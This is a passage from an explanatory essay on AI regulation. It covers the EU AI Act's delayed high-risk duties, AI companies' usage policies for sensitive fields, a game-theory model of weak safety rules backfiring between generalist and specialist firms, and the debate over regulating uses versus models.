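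The original provider must normally cooperate with a firm that turns its system into a high-risk one and give that firm technical information, unless it clearly prohibited that change. Such an exclusion can therefore leave the duties with the party that knows least about the model. Firms that build directly on a general-purpose model are better off, because a separate chapter of the Act requires model companies to give them documentation. Even so, CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, warns that operators must anticipate when a new use will bring new duties.

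A school that adopts a chatbot for grading has arguably changed the chatbot's purpose, but it is less clear whether a single teacher who uses one without telling anybody has done so. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on these questions. Even with guidelines, enforcement will be difficult, because perhaps only the teacher and the chatbot company will know how the essays were marked.

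### The delay to December 2027

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The list of uses was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force six days earlier and postponed it.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as grading and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

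According to the regulation, late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Companies that follow the official standards are presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. Without those standards, a small provider has to work out for itself what meets the Act's requirements. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

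If companies have already dropped grading tools because of the Act, they were anticipating duties that may change again. Researchers could run a better test by counting new grading tools and new tutors that don't grade, before and after December 2027, much as the YouTube study compared children's channels with others. Both kinds of product need similar technology and are sold to the same schools, so a fall in new grading tools alone would be good evidence that the high-risk duties had caused it.

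The 2026 regulation also gave a provider's declared purpose more weight in defining safety components and less in deciding which AI is banned. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, on the legal website euaiact.com, explains that AI now counts as a safety component only if its failure would endanger people or if it has a safety function, which depends on the purpose the provider sets. The regulation also added bans, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Whatever purpose the provider declares, these bans cover a general image generator if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards.

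### What AI companies require of their customers

Companies that sell access to models have their own lists of sensitive uses. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 set extra conditions for products that advise consumers, or help make decisions about them, in fields such as law, healthcare, insurance, finance and academic testing. A qualified professional had to review the output before it reached the consumer, and Anthropic's customer had to disclose that it was using AI. Advice on sleep, stress, diet or exercise did not count as healthcare, a distinction close to the one the FDA makes for wellness products. Organisations serving minors had to add safeguards such as age checks and content filters, although Anthropic's own chatbot was for adults only.

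OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 barred people from using its services to give tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical or legal advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. They also barred automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas including education, credit and medicine. Both companies revise these rules, so the current versions may differ.

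Rules like these can put a specialised tool at a disadvantage. If an app charges tenants €10 a month to answer questions about their leases, and a lawyer checks each answer at a cost of €5, the app loses €40 a month on a tenant who asks ten questions. The same tenant can get an immediate answer from a general chatbot, with no lawyer involved. Unlike the lease app's maker, the maker of a health app can avoid such rules by limiting the app to sleep and stress and, like Woebot Health, leaving depression off the label.

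This shows that developers have a reason to avoid sensitive uses, but it doesn't show that many have done so. AI companies are well placed to find out, because they know which customers they turned away and which changed their products after a rule changed. Outside researchers could compare apps in the restricted fields with other apps built on the same models.

The rules could also produce better specialised tools. Anthropic's condition resembles the human supervision in the Therabot trial. If that supervision partly explains Therabot's success, an app without it would be cheaper but might not be worth having.

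### A model of rules that backfire

Economic theory suggests another way for rules on specialised tools to go wrong. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a generalist, which builds an AI technology, and a specialist, which adapts it for a particular use. The game runs in this order:

1. A regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist or both.
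2. The two companies agree how to share the revenue.
3. The generalist invests in safety or abstains.
4. The specialist adds more safety or abstains.
5. The product earns revenue, which rises with its safety. If either company abstained, both get nothing.

In the simplest version, safety is a single number. Call the generalist's contribution g and the specialist's s, so that the finished product has safety g + s. If the companies split the revenue equally and every other constant is 1, their profits are

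generalist: ½(g + s) − g²

specialist: ½(g + s) − s²

Each company pays the whole cost of its own contribution but gets only half of the revenue from it. Without rules, each does best by contributing 0.25. The table shows the results of the model's formulas for that case and three others.

| Minimum safety | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
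|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Specialist 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Generalist 0.30, specialist 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.210 | 0.210 |

A minimum safety level of 0.38 leaves the finished product below the 0.50 it would have reached with no rule. The generalist knows that the specialist must bring the product up to 0.38 whatever happens, so it stops spending on safety and leaves all the safety work to the specialist. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum has this effect however the companies split the revenue, as long as each gets a share.

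A stricter minimum for the specialist alone raises safety, but the generalist contributes only enough to stop the specialist from giving up. Minimums for both companies work better. Each company wants the other to invest more, but neither can rely on a promise, because the specialist moves last and would gain by cutting back. With both minimums in place, each can count on the other's investment, and in the last row of the table both companies earn more than they did without regulation.

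Laufer and colleagues also model performance alongside safety. In one simulation with three specialists, a safety minimum for the specialists alone lowered safety in two of the three fields, while minimums for everyone raised it. They conclude that well-placed rules can also improve performance, because each company can invest knowing that the other will.

The model predicts that products will become less safe rather than disappear. The specialist can leave the market, but the generalist has a strong reason to prevent that because it earns nothing without the specialist. That assumption fits a company that only sells models to app makers. OpenAI also offers ChatGPT directly to the public, and some people who lost a specialised app would presumably use ChatGPT instead. In the third row of the table, if the generalist contributed nothing, the specialist would receive 0.30 and spend 0.36, so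 it would leave. A generalist with its own users might let that happen. That possibility goes beyond what Laufer and colleagues modelled, and their results are theoretical, with no data on real companies.

The AI Act regulates both the general-purpose developer and the specialist, as in the model's best case, but its duties on general-purpose models mostly concern documentation, copyright and large-scale dangers. They don't set a minimum for fair marking or for how a chatbot treats a distressed child, so on those aspects of safety the Act is closer to regulating the specialist alone.

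### Regulating uses or models

El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, argue that the Act wrongly restricts some specialised systems more than general ones, which they attribute to lobbying by large AI companies. They compare this to giving a family doctor more freedom than an eye surgeon to operate on eyes, whereas medical rules place tighter limits on less specialised doctors.

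The comparison with a family doctor is partly unfair to the Act, because a general chatbot has no more freedom than a specialised tool to give pupils their final grades. Under the draft guidelines, the chatbot could be high-risk if its provider failed to exclude that use. But unlike a doctor's patients, millions of people can use a chatbot for sensitive tasks themselves. El-Mhamdi and colleagues are right about what happens in practice, since general tools reach sensitive uses without the review that specialised tools would get.

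They also argue that specialised systems are easier to specify, test and secure. A tutor that only teaches fractions can be wrong in fewer ways than a chatbot that will discuss anything. But they acknowledge that statistical theory gives reasons to expect a model trained on pooled data from many fields to make smaller errors than separate models trained on one field each. They answer that pooling takes more computing power and makes it easier to corrupt the data or identify people from it. Those are real drawbacks, but if the general model is also the better tutor, a child may lose little when the specialised one disappears.

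The opposite argument is that regulators should control uses rather than models, because the harm depends on the use. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that worries about a chatbot that screens patients may not apply to one that corrects grammar. Similarly, the European Commission says it keeps the Act's list short to spare most AI systems unnecessary burdens. A rule on models would also have to anticipate every use, and it could be too strict for correcting grammar and too lax for medicine.

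This argument is convincing for uses that an organisation controls. If a bank decides to score loan applicants with AI, a regulator can hold the bank responsible whichever product it chose. The argument is much less convincing when a teenager asks a chatbot for advice. Nobody else has decided on that use, so a use-based law can regulate only the teenager or the company that made the chatbot. Supporters of use-based rules would need to say which of the two they would regulate.

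The ban on abusive images suggests a compromise. It targets a particular harm, so the developer of a grammar checker has little to do to comply, but it covers general tools that foreseeably cause that harm, however they are marketed. This approach works for images partly because the banned content is fairly easy to recognise. Bad advice to an unhappy teenager is much harder to define, as New York found when it tried to list the unsafe features of a conversation.
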